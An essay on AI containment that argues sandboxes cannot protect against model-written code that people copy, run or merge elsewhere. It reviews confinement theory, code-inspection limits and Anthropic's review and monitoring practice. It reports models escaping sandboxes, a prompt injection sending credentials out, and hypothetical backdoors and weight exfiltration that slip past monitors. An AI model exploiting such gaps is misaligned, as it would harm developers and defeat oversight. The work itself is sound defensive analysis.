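# Researchers Running Model-Written Code Outside the Sandbox

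## Sandboxes and how people take code out of them

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that identify an authorised user). Companies that develop artificial intelligence use sandboxes for language models that write and run code, because they do not fully trust the models to behave well. But employees of these companies copy the code, run it on their own machines and build it into shared software. The sandbox's restrictions no longer apply there, and the code has the same access as whoever runs it.

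In a transfer, a person moves model output from a sandbox to a setting with more access by copying, running or deploying it. Containment is the practice of limiting what a model can reach and affect, regardless of what it tries to do. Transfers matter for containment because a company may confine a model tightly and then run the model's code with almost no limits.

### What a sandbox restricts

A program ordinarily has the privileges of the person who starts it, meaning the files, networks, credentials and actions available to that person on that machine. This is also true of programs that a language model starts. Coding agents, which are models that issue commands to a computer and act on the results, run with the same permissions as their user, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide by NVIDIA's security testers. A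 sandbox removes most of those permissions.

Sandboxes vary in how much they restrict. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a strict one for programmers who build on the company's Claude models. Claude's commands run on Anthropic's servers with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space. They cannot connect to the internet, even to fetch a missing software library, and they can open files only in a single workspace directory. A command that exceeds the maximum running time ends in an error, so a faulty program cannot run indefinitely.

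Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's own computer, and its sandbox is off by default. When the sandbox is on, Claude's commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and can connect only to approved internet hosts. By default, they can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Someone who knows only that a model "runs in a sandbox" therefore does not know much about what it can reach.

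The network restriction is a form of egress control, which limits what data may leave a system, where it may go and how fast. NVIDIA puts it first among the controls it considers mandatory because it blocks the simplest routes for exfiltration, or moving data out of an organisation's control without authorisation. An AI developer's most important data to protect may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of weights among the company's usual risks. It reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

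Credentials need separate protection because a program with a valid key can often do damage through connections that the network rules allow. The usual solution is to keep the key outside the sandbox. In the sandboxes described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, a relay program on the user's computer adds the key to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an outside attacker or a model that has found an unexpected way to finish its task.

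Sandboxes are attractive mainly because they limit the harm code can do, whatever the cause. Training a model to behave well, or having a second model screen its actions, makes failures less frequent but does not eliminate them. On one test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over a hundred attempts. The company has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, treats the agent as the adversary and declares the reason for its hostility immaterial.

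In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The survey had only 68 coding-agent users, recruited largely through Prasakis's contacts and university forums, and Prasakis regards the figure as anecdotal.

### Three kinds of transfer

One invented example illustrates all three. A model at an AI company works in a sandbox with the same limits as Anthropic's code execution tool. A researcher uploads a sample of training logs, which record a model's error rate, speed and hardware faults during training, and asks for a script that finds when training became unstable. The model writes about two hundred lines, runs them on the sample and returns a plausible chart. The full logs are in the company's cloud storage and are much too large to upload, so the researcher downloads the script and runs it on a workstation that holds cloud credentials.

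This is not reckless by ordinary standards, since the researcher asked for the script in order to run it on the real logs. But what the script can access and affect has changed completely, even though its code is the same.

| | Before: in the sandbox | After: on the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The log sample and the rest of one workspace | Everything the researcher's account can open, including source code |
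| Network | None | The internet and internal services, except where the company's egress controls block them |
| Credentials | None | The researcher's cloud credentials, access tokens and login keys for other machines |
| Computing | One processor, 5 GiB of memory, a time limit | The whole workstation, and any cloud machines the credentials can start |
| Identity | The model's session | The researcher |

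The right-hand column is typical of developers' machines. NVIDIA says these commonly hold cloud credentials, tokens in project files, and SSH keys, which log a person in to other computers. Whether the script could reach model weights depends on what the researcher's credentials give access to, which might be a lot at a company that grants its research staff broad storage access.

The successful test in the sandbox gives less assurance than it seems to. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a similar workflow in a tool for research groups. The tool runs Python code in a sandbox and gives the user the script, the data and the figure together, with a label showing whether the code was executed or only checked in some weaker way. The paper states that execution shows the code runs without error, not that the result is correct. A test in a sandbox without credentials also does not show what a script would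 do on a machine that has them.

**Copying code into a notebook or terminal.** A terminal is a window for typing commands, and a notebook is a document in which researchers run short pieces of code and see each result underneath. Suppose the researcher skips the download and pastes thirty lines of the script into a notebook that is already connected to the log storage. Those lines run with the researcher's privileges and can use the open connection. The code stays in the notebook, or in the command history if the researcher used a terminal, but there is no record that a model wrote it. Sandboxes for agents generally do not cover this case. Even in Claude Code's strict mode, commands that a developer types usually run outside the sandbox, with the same access as in any other terminal. Docker also warns that programs in its sandboxes can write text to the user's clipboard, so users should check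 the clipboard before pasting from it after running untrusted code.

**Running a file or package that the model produced.** The log script in the table is one example. Another would be a package, which is a bundle of code that other programs install and reuse. The code gains the privileges of the account that runs it. If the researcher submits the script to a shared computing cluster, it may run with the cluster job's privileges, which can exceed the researcher's own. This ordinarily leaves records of a download and a running program, both under the researcher's name. Anthropic cryptographically signs images, video and audio that users download from its code execution tool, to identify itself as the issuer. It does not sign text files, so the researcher's script would carry no mark of its origin, even though the chart it drew would.

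A person can also run a file without choosing to. Some sandboxes share a project folder directly with the user's computer, and Docker warns that some files in it can execute during normal work, when a developer saves a version of the project, builds it or opens it in an editor. Some of these files do not appear in the usual listing of changes. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, cites a series of seven reported escapes from coding-agent sandboxes and notes that most happened without breaking the sandbox, when a tool outside it later ran a file that the agent had left in the workspace. Those cases are closer to transfers than to break-outs, although the person may never have known there was anything to run. Docker advises treating files from a sandbox like a pull request (a proposed code change) from an untrusted contributor, and reviewing them first.

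**Merging or deploying the code.** To merge code is to add it to a codebase that other people share, and to deploy it is to put it into service. For example, a researcher who finds the log script useful might add it to the team's common tools, where an automatic job runs it every night over the logs of every training run. The script then no longer depends on one person's access. It has the privileges of the job's account and of each colleague who runs it by hand. This kind of transfer leaves the best record, since version-control software such as Git stores who submitted a change and when, and many teams also keep the reviewer's approval. However, the name recorded is normally the employee's, and the model's part shows only if a person or a tool has noted it. Merging tends to be a deliberate step. In one of Docker's modes, the agent works on a private copy of the project, and its changes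 don't enter the user's own files until the user fetches them and then merges them or checks them out.

### What "unmonitored" means here

AI companies monitor their models' sessions. In Anthropic's main system, described in a risk report from April 2026, other Claude models read internal users' prompts and the replies, including the commands an agent issues, and pass the most worrying cases to researchers. OpenAI's internal monitor covers the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their outputs, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand.

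In the example, a monitor of this sort could read the researcher's request, the two hundred lines of code and the test on the sample. This is useful because the text alone might be enough to flag a script that plainly copies credentials. But the monitor cannot detect what happens after the download, such as the researcher changing a file path, running the script with cloud credentials available, or passing it to a colleague. A run that is unmonitored in this sense may still leave plenty of records, but they are records of an employee at work. The workstation shows a program that the researcher started, and the storage service shows the researcher's credentials opening logs that the researcher is allowed to read.

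Other safeguards apply to that later stage. Anthropic lists two separate ways of catching harmful actions: reviews of past code by people and models, and security systems that look for intrusions. It adds that its staff usually review the model's work rather than trusting it blindly. These checks can catch a bad script, but harm is harder to detect when each action looks proper on its own, as it may. Anthropic describes the same problem with agents misled by a poisoned document, since the log contains only a successful, authorised request once the data has been taken.

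Monitoring software outside a sandbox can also miss what happens inside it, as corporate security teams found when Anthropic released a product that confines Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). A company in that position would have one set of tools that records how the script was written and another that records what it did, and somebody would have to connect the two records.

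### How a transfer differs from neighbouring risks

Anthropic defines a sandbox escape as a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should be isolated from. Prasakis gives the example of an OpenAI agent that chained several vulnerabilities together to reach the internet, and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, the sandbox stays intact when the researcher downloads the log script, and a stronger virtual machine would not change what the script can do on the workstation. Better isolation helps prevent escapes, but it helps with transfers only if the later run is isolated as well, a limit related to what computer scientists call the confinement problem.

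A malicious employee could steal weights with the same credentials and leave much the same trail, but the researcher wants a chart of unstable training and does not know that the script might do anything else. At worst, the researcher is what security specialists call an unwitting insider, whom screening staff for grievances or debts would not identify.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a code repository. An injection can lead a model to write harmful code that a transfer then takes out of the sandbox, so the two may well occur together, but either can also occur alone. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The employee ran it on a version of Claude Code that could already read the machine's files, and in 24 of 25 repetitions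 Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. No code had to leave a sandbox, but as in a transfer, somebody else's instructions ran on an employee's authority. Because the request came from a legitimate user, there was nothing anomalous for Anthropic's screening models to detect, and the company concluded that only egress controls and limits on file access would have stopped the attack.

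The log script could cause harm for several reasons. The model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and might have added lines that send data elsewhere. An outsider might have manipulated it into adding the same lines. Or the model might have made a mistake. For example, a clean-up step that deleted temporary files in the sandbox could delete the only copy of last month's logs when run on the workstation. Evidence about a model's motives helps in estimating how likely each of these is, but hardly helps in estimating how bad the harm could get, because the script has the same privileges in every case. NVIDIA's detailed guidance on confining agents expressly leaves aside the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as the user's responsibility. In this example the user is the researcher, whose chart looks right but whose two-hundred-line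 script nobody else has read.

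## The argument that isolation cannot cover code people use

Programmers wanted to run untrusted code long before language models wrote code. The theory they developed in the 1970s and 1980s covers much of what could go wrong with the log script, and later writers on advanced AI extended it to machines that might manipulate the people guarding them. These texts support an argument that a sandbox cannot protect people from code they use outside it.

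### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program that belongs to someone else. The customer can stop the service from opening any other data, but the service may still leak the private data to its owner or fail to do what its owner advertised. The confinement problem is how to prevent the leaks, so that the service can send information only to the program that called it.

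Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the service's owner can open, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can read a message in the machine's changing speed. He called the bill a legitimate channel and the changing speed a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

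Lampson considered forbidding a confined program from calling any other program, which would prevent all of this, but rejected the rule as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a message. He proposed instead that a confined program may call an untrusted one only if that program is also confined. For covert channels, he suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on how much the channels carry. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the other channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

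Lampson's definition of confinement exempts the caller. In the log example, the researcher is in effect the caller, so the script leaves the sandbox by the one path that every confinement scheme has to keep open. Lampson also pointed out that confinement applies to a particular run, not to the program itself, so it does not carry over when the script runs on the workstation.

The script's behavior on the workstation falls under the other danger, that a program may not do what its author advertised. Lampson saw no general technical solution to this "short of program certification", but he thought dissatisfied customers would at least have incorrect outputs as evidence. This is less reassuring when the output is itself a program, because a script can draw a correct chart and copy a credential in the same run.

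### AI boxing

Writers on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, often call confinement "boxing". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle cannot handle objects or connect to a network, but it can still affect the world through what people do with its answers.

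*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) includes a diagram of a layered container and the ways out of it. Most of the escape routes require a security flaw in some layer, such as the virtual machine, but two run through the system's outputs and need no such flaw. The paper treats these two as more critical to defend against because they reduce the number of layers that provide protection.

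Babcock and colleagues worried about human operators for a similar reason. They cited role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, played a confined AI and persuaded the people playing its gatekeepers to release it, although they would have gained money by refusing. Babcock and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI should not hold two-way conversations at all. The experiments were informal, and they are only loosely relevant to transfers because the gatekeepers knew they were deciding whether to let something out, while the researcher with the log script is thinking only about a chart.

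Their later *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) comes closer to the researcher's situation. It warns that the actions that release an AI "can look harmless or unrelated", and notes that nobody had yet explored how an AI might get people to open a container by accident. But it assumes that only a few people would deal with the AGI directly, so a developer could screen and train them carefully. That assumption does not fit a company whose research staff routinely ask models for scripts.

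### The premises

The argument about transfers combines these ideas:

1. A contained model is useful only if people use its output.
2. Code that people use gains the privileges of whoever runs it.
3. No inspection can certify arbitrary code as safe.
4. Therefore, containment is no stronger than the checks on transfers.

The conclusion depends mostly on the premises about use and privileges. If people take code out of the sandbox and run it with their own access, any protection has to come from something other than the sandbox. Under the premise about inspection, a check on the code also cannot be perfect in every case. "Checks on transfers" therefore has to include limits on the machine where the code ends up. If the researcher's workstation cannot reach the model weights, the script cannot reach them either, even if it was badly reviewed.

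*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a simulated world that leaks no information to ours is "impossible, or at least pointless". Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar position from experiments with self-copying programs. He found that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, but thought it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

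The premise holds for models that a company uses for work, but models under test are an exception. Babcock and colleagues designed their containers for testing, and a company can learn a lot about a model's abilities from code that it runs once in a sandbox and then deletes.

Stricter isolation may even encourage researchers to move code out of the sandbox. The 2017 guidelines warn that a researcher may break something critical to security to work around a container's limitations, and the 2016 paper predicts that developers will make unintended connections to computers that are supposed to have none. If a sandbox cannot hold the full training logs, the researcher has a good reason to take the script elsewhere.

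Cohen treated a user and a program acting for that user as the same thing, because a program always acts as somebody's surrogate. His viruses spread when a user runs a colleague's infected program, which lets the virus use that user's authorisations to alter their files too. Cohen wrote that the user's cooperation may be "witting or unwitting". He described the path through the user as the most commonly ignored way for information to travel, but he set it aside along with other covert paths.

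This premise describes a default, which a sandbox overrides. It is true of the researcher's workstation because nobody has arranged anything else.

### A size example

Limits on outgoing data work well against the theft of weights because weights are very large, but they do little about code, which is small. For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the company limits traffic out of the model's environment to 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second, sending the weights out would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

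| What moves | Size | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through the limit | 1 terabyte | 100 kilobytes a second | About 116 days |
| A script, through the same limit | 5 kilobytes | 100 kilobytes a second | One-twentieth of a second |
| Weights, from a machine without the limit | 1 terabyte | 125 megabytes a second | About 2 hours 13 minutes |

A delay of 116 days is valuable. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts over days or weeks that security staff may be able to interrupt, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. They propose checking a model's ordinary replies for hidden weights, and estimate that this would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

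The script is too small for the limit to matter. The last row of the table applies if the script then runs on a machine that has both access to the weights and an ordinary gigabit connection. If the company put the same limit around every machine that can read the weights, the theft would again take 116 days wherever the script ran, as long as the thief could not use several connections at once.

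### Whether inspection can certify code

Reading a script before running it, the obvious check, can fail even when the reader makes no mistake, as Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people read into the binary the computer runs. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version has to compile the next.

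Thompson first altered a compiler to recognise the source code of the login program and produce a binary that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both alterations into the new binary. He could then compile this version once, install the binary and delete the alterations from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, and every login program it compiled would still accept his password, although the source code of both programs looked clean.

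Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The subtitle of his lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more, but that is little help when the author is an untrusted model.

How far this applies to the log script depends on what else the researcher installs. Thompson's attack needed control of the compiler, and a model that writes two hundred lines of Python does not normally control the program that runs them. With a clean installation and familiar libraries, reading the script closely would reveal a good deal. But if the script calls a package that the model also produced, the package may be harmful even if the script is not. The original attack also has a defence, which an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture traces to a doctoral dissertation. A programmer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second,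 independent compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one.

Computability theory sets another limit, which applies even if a checker can see everything. A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) uses it to prove that no checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any harmless program T, someone could write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if T finishes, so a checker that could always detect harm would also determine whether T halts, and no algorithm can do that for every T.

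In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) had earlier given an even shorter proof that no virus detector can always be right. He imagined a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector declares it clean, so whichever answer the detector gives is wrong.

These proofs concern arbitrary programs, which a company seldom has to judge. The log script reads some files, does arithmetic and draws a chart, and a competent reviewer might well establish that it does nothing else. The reviewer can also reject any script that is too convoluted to understand. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show the drawback of such caution. If a model can produce every possible string of text, a computerised guard that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. But their theorem sets no minimum on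 the guard's average error, so a check could still be extremely accurate on the scripts that employees actually submit.

Average accuracy is less reassuring against an adversary, which here might be the model itself. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss from each use at ασλ or more, where α is the probability that an adversary is at work, σ is the probability that the adversary then gets something forbidden past the guard, and λ is the least damage this would do. Better performance on ordinary scripts would not reduce this minimum. With invented figures, if one script in a thousand is adversarial, one in ten of those gets through, and each that does causes at least $100 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $10,000 per script.

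The same paper proves that monitoring a program as it runs can succeed where reading it cannot. A monitor that sees every action in advance, and can stop it, can block exactly the actions on a specified list. This does not help if the harm lies in delivering text, such as a script downloaded from a sandbox, because the monitor then has to judge the text before releasing it, which is the original problem. A monitor on the workstation has an easier task because it only has to block the script's listed actions, such as contacting an unapproved host. That is a strong reason to put controls where the code runs as well as where the model writes it.

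### Restricted languages and machine-checked proofs

The premise about inspection applies to arbitrary code, and a company can refuse to accept arbitrary code. If a checker can calculate from a program's text how many steps it will take, it can run the program for that many steps and see whether it does anything harmful on a given input. Amer and colleagues add that a restriction on accepted code has to limit what programs can compute, since a rule about layout or format would not make harm decidable.

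Cohen's extreme case was a system that can only display a file, which stops viruses from spreading but also makes it useless for developing software. For the training logs, a company could choose something in between, such as a query language that can only select, average and plot. The model's query could produce a misleading chart, but the language would have no command for opening a network connection. Flaws in the software that runs the language could still let a query get around these limits. Babcock and colleagues note that programs in safe languages usually call libraries written in unsafe ones, and that researchers have corrupted a computer's memory from JavaScript by exploiting a weakness in the hardware.

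Proofs allow a wider range of programs. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposes a scheme in which the recipient of a program writes a formal safety policy, and whoever wrote the program supplies a proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker on the recipient's computer verifies the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. The recipient has to trust only the checker and the policy, so an untrusted model could write both the program and its proof.

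This does not contradict the undecidability results. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may be very hard, and some safe programs may have no proof that the scheme accepts, so the recipient declines to run them. The proof guarantees only what the policy specifies. One of Necula's examples was a short routine that adds up a list of numbers. The proof established that the routine read only valid memory and returned an integer, but not that the integer was the right total. For the log script, someone would have to specify which files it may read and where it may send data, and a proof would not rule out misuse of those permitted routes.

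In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built a language that keeps trusted and untrusted information apart unless a program explicitly reclassifies it. They proved a theorem about this separation in Lean, a language that checks proofs by machine. The theorem covers AI agents that generate code, and it applies to the actual program that runs them. It would not cover the same code run in an ordinary Python notebook, because a different program would be running it.

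### Objections

None of the premises depends on the model's aims, so the argument applies even when the model is trying to help, as is presumably the case for most scripts. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AGI whose only goal is a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code. The AGI might do the same, find that its score rises, and look for further flaws that let it out onto the host computer, without any hostility to people. A more ordinary example is a script that deletes the wrong files.

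The objection is stronger as a point about probability. Evidence that a model behaves well lowers α in the formula above, and the expected loss falls in proportion, so a company can reasonably check that model's code less. But a company that relied on that evidence alone would lose the main benefit of a sandbox, which is that it limits the damage even if the model behaves badly.

Another response is to accept only outputs that are easy to check. Babcock and colleagues discuss the strictest version, in which an AI answers a small number of yes-or-no questions. They class this as "heavy" containment, meaning it severely hampers development or usefulness, and they doubt that researchers in a competitive field would accept it. Milder versions are more practical. For example, the researcher could write the log script and ask the model only for a threshold and a time window, two numbers that are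 quick to check against a sensible range. But many requests cannot be reduced to a few numbers, and people often ask a model for code because they do not want to write it themselves. Richer outputs also bring back some of the risk even when they are not programs, since an image can carry a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the software that displays it.

The most direct answer is that code need not gain its user's privileges, because the user can run it in a second sandbox. This would also follow Lampson's rule about calling untrusted programs. The researcher could run the script in an environment that can read the full logs but has no credentials, network connection or permission to change the originals. The script could then neither send the logs away nor delete them. This answer seems to succeed for this task, provided that the researcher uses the second sandbox.

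Isolation is less effective when the task needs more access. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on Linux computers, argues that confining a single process cannot break up the combination of private data, outside communication and untrusted content, because a legitimate step often needs all three. Other designs work only if nothing can bypass them. *Kairos* (2026) assumes that an agent can affect the outside world only through channels that its monitor controls, but the monitor does not control an employee who copies code from the screen into a terminal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not give complete protection if the code inside can reach a helper tool that runs outside it.

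Even a sandbox with no technical flaws has to permit some actions. *Airlock* (2026) uses hardware to keep its controls working after an agent has taken over the operating system, but it does not claim to determine the intent behind actions that the policy allows. If the log script becomes a nightly job that posts its chart to the team's internal page, it needs the logs and a network connection at the same time. The list of hosts it may contact then matters more than how hard the sandbox is to escape.

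## What AI companies disclose about running model-written code

If a sandbox protects a company only as well as the checks on what leaves it, then the number of transfers out of it and the attention each one gets both matter. AI companies have published some figures on both. Most come from Anthropic and concern merged code, which leaves a better record than other kinds of transfer.

### How much code, and how long it would take to read

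In June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report described Claude's share of the code merged into its production codebases as "a large majority". For Claude Code's own code, the share is about 90%.

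The number of changes has grown quickly too. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May, and more than 30,000 a day as of September, into its monorepo, a single store of code that many projects share. It added that writing code no longer delays its work, but the tools for storing, building and testing code now do, because engineers designed them for the pace at which people write code.

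The September figure seems to describe the busiest days. Willison's (2026) blog post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, which has the same title as the company's own post, reproduces Anthropic's chart of daily merges. The weekday count rises from about 1,000 changes in January to about 3,000 by late May and about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September.

To estimate how much human time reviewing these changes would take, suppose that one person spends five minutes reading each change and that a full-time reader works eight hours a day.

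| | Changes a day | Reading time a day | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, average | 2,500 | About 208 hours | 26 |
| Early September | 17,000 | About 1,417 hours | 177 |
| September, busiest days | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 313 |

Five minutes is an invented figure. Reading the two-hundred-line log script in that time would mean reading 40 lines a minute. At that speed, a reader might notice an odd network connection but probably couldn't work out what every line does. A large company could pay 313 people to read code all day, but on these assumptions it would have needed twelve times as many readers in September as in May.

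### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Anthropic keeps Claude Code in a separate repository, so the monorepo figures do not include it, but the team that builds it has had the same problem. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, calls line-by-line human review "incredibly difficult if not impossible" at the team's current speed. The team therefore moved most of the reading to machines. A typical change now goes through these steps:

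1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that looks for common mistakes. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. Once the pull request is open, a required set of automated checks tests the code on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the review ranks the surviving ones by severity.
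4. Claude carries out a separate security review. An unresolved finding from this review or the previous one blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, which is a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
6. The change joins a queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the shared code.
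7. After the merge, the new feature sits behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first.
8. The feature goes to users who get the newest releases, and later to those on the stable version. The author and the engineers on call watch for trouble, and they can fix the code, switch off the flag or revert the change, which means undoing it.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, the parts that always need a person's approval include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks. An agent's approval never meets this requirement.

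The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. The author will often be the engineer who asked Claude for the change, so a change could reach other people's computers after only that engineer has looked at it. The goal also doesn't measure how much of the code that person reads. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that an agent commonly does the follow-up work on a pull request, such as fixing a problem that a reviewer found while the author was busy elsewhere. The merged version may then contain lines the author hasn't seen, unless they check again.

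Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed "mandatory manual review" among the safeguards for its shared codebases, along with an automated review by Claude that could not block a merge. By October, the automated review in the Claude Code repository could block a merge, and some changes there needed no human approval. It is unclear whether the monorepo's rules have changed in the same way.

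Machine review is attractive at this volume because it does not tire and can cover every change. Its main weakness is that every reviewer is Claude, so the reviewers may share a blind spot with each other and with the model that wrote the code. In paddo's own work, other companies' models did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. As paddo acknowledges, this evidence is rough. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review.

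Early use by employees protects customers, because a feature that crashes or deletes files will probably affect an Anthropic engineer before it reaches anyone else. But it also shifts some of the risk to Anthropic. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the first people to run new model-written code without a sandbox may be those whose credentials give access to Anthropic's internal systems. Early use is a reasonable way to find ordinary bugs, but it is poorly suited to finding code that quietly copies a key.

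### What a falling revert rate shows

From June to September, pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang treats reverts and incidents as a guardrail because a rise in them would mean the team had only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing it.

The figures are good evidence that ordinary quality did not collapse when people read less, but they do not show that the total number of reverts fell. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60, the share reverted would have fallen 40%, from 5% to 3%, even though there were ten more reverts. In reality, merges more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40%, so the total could have risen or fallen.

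They also don't show that the review process caused the improvement. Anthropic released several new models between June and September, and better models may have written better code. The team can also fix a fault with a further change, which would not count as a revert.

A falling revert rate is very weak evidence about deliberate harm, because people revert a change when they notice a problem, and a competent saboteur would write code that works. If the log script drew its chart correctly and also sent a credential to an outside address, nobody would see a reason to revert it. A successful backdoor (a hidden way into a system) would count in the revert rate as a change that needed no repair. Fast rollback, the last of the team's defences, would also help much less, because reverting the code does not recover data that has already been sent out.

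A better measure would be to plant harmful changes on purpose and count how many the reviewers catch. According to paddo, the team does something related for ordinary faults, turning every past incident into a test for the AI reviewer and dropping any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. Those tests come from problems somebody eventually noticed, so they probably under-represent subtle ones.

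### Code that never becomes a pull request

The log script would not appear in any of these figures when the researcher downloaded and ran it. It would become a merged change only if the researcher later added it to the team's common tools. The same is true of lines pasted into a notebook, analyses that someone runs once and deletes, and much of the code that researchers write to test models.

This category appears to be large. Anthropic's automated checks fetch copies of its code about 25 million times a day, and that count excludes developers' own environments, agents' sandboxes and research jobs, for which the company gave no figures. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's explanation that its AI-assisted review mainly covers infrastructure code because researchers merge their code into the primary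 codebase less consistently. According to the February risk report, security-relevant code also goes through review much more consistently than code for early-stage research.

It makes sense to give the closest review to code that protects the company, but calling a program "research code" doesn't indicate what privileges it has. The log script is clearly research code, and it runs on a workstation with cloud credentials.

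Evaluation code is a special case because a company often has to run a model's program to judge it. The software that does this, called a test harness, gives the model a problem, runs its answer and records the score. If the harness has access to the answer key, other people's results or the internet, the model's program may have it too. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for this weakness. Each test imitates something malicious code might try, such as reading sensitive information, altering files or contacting an outside computer, and the operator sees whether the harness allows it. The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source system for assessing AI models, and found that the results gave its developers useful guidance on strengthening it. A harness that passes the tests blocks the actions they imitate but may not block others. The study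 did not survey the harnesses that large AI companies use internally.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A separate system monitors the training runs. The company logs everything the model does in reinforcement learning and in most evaluations, so investigators can review it later, provided nobody has tampered with the logs. Many of the programs that models write during training and evaluations run automatically inside a sandbox. They become transfers only if a researcher reruns them by hand on a machine with more access, perhaps to find out why they failed.

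No AI company appears to have published how many model-written scripts its staff run outside a sandbox, how many of those someone reads first, or what credentials the scripts can use. The companies may not know, because moving a script out of the sandbox leaves little record that a model wrote it.

### What company risk reports rely on

In risk reports, AI companies argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff then used most, and judged the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed a nearly identical argument that Anthropic had published separately.

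Two of the report's eight "pathways" to catastrophe are closely related to transfers. In one, the model plants backdoors that are easy for later models to find but hard for people. In the other, called self-exfiltration, it copies model weights to an outside server and sets itself up to run there. Anthropic rated each factor that makes these outcomes less likely.

| Mitigating factor | Code backdoors | Self-exfiltration |
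|---|---|---|
| The model seems not to have goals that would lead it to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Moderate |
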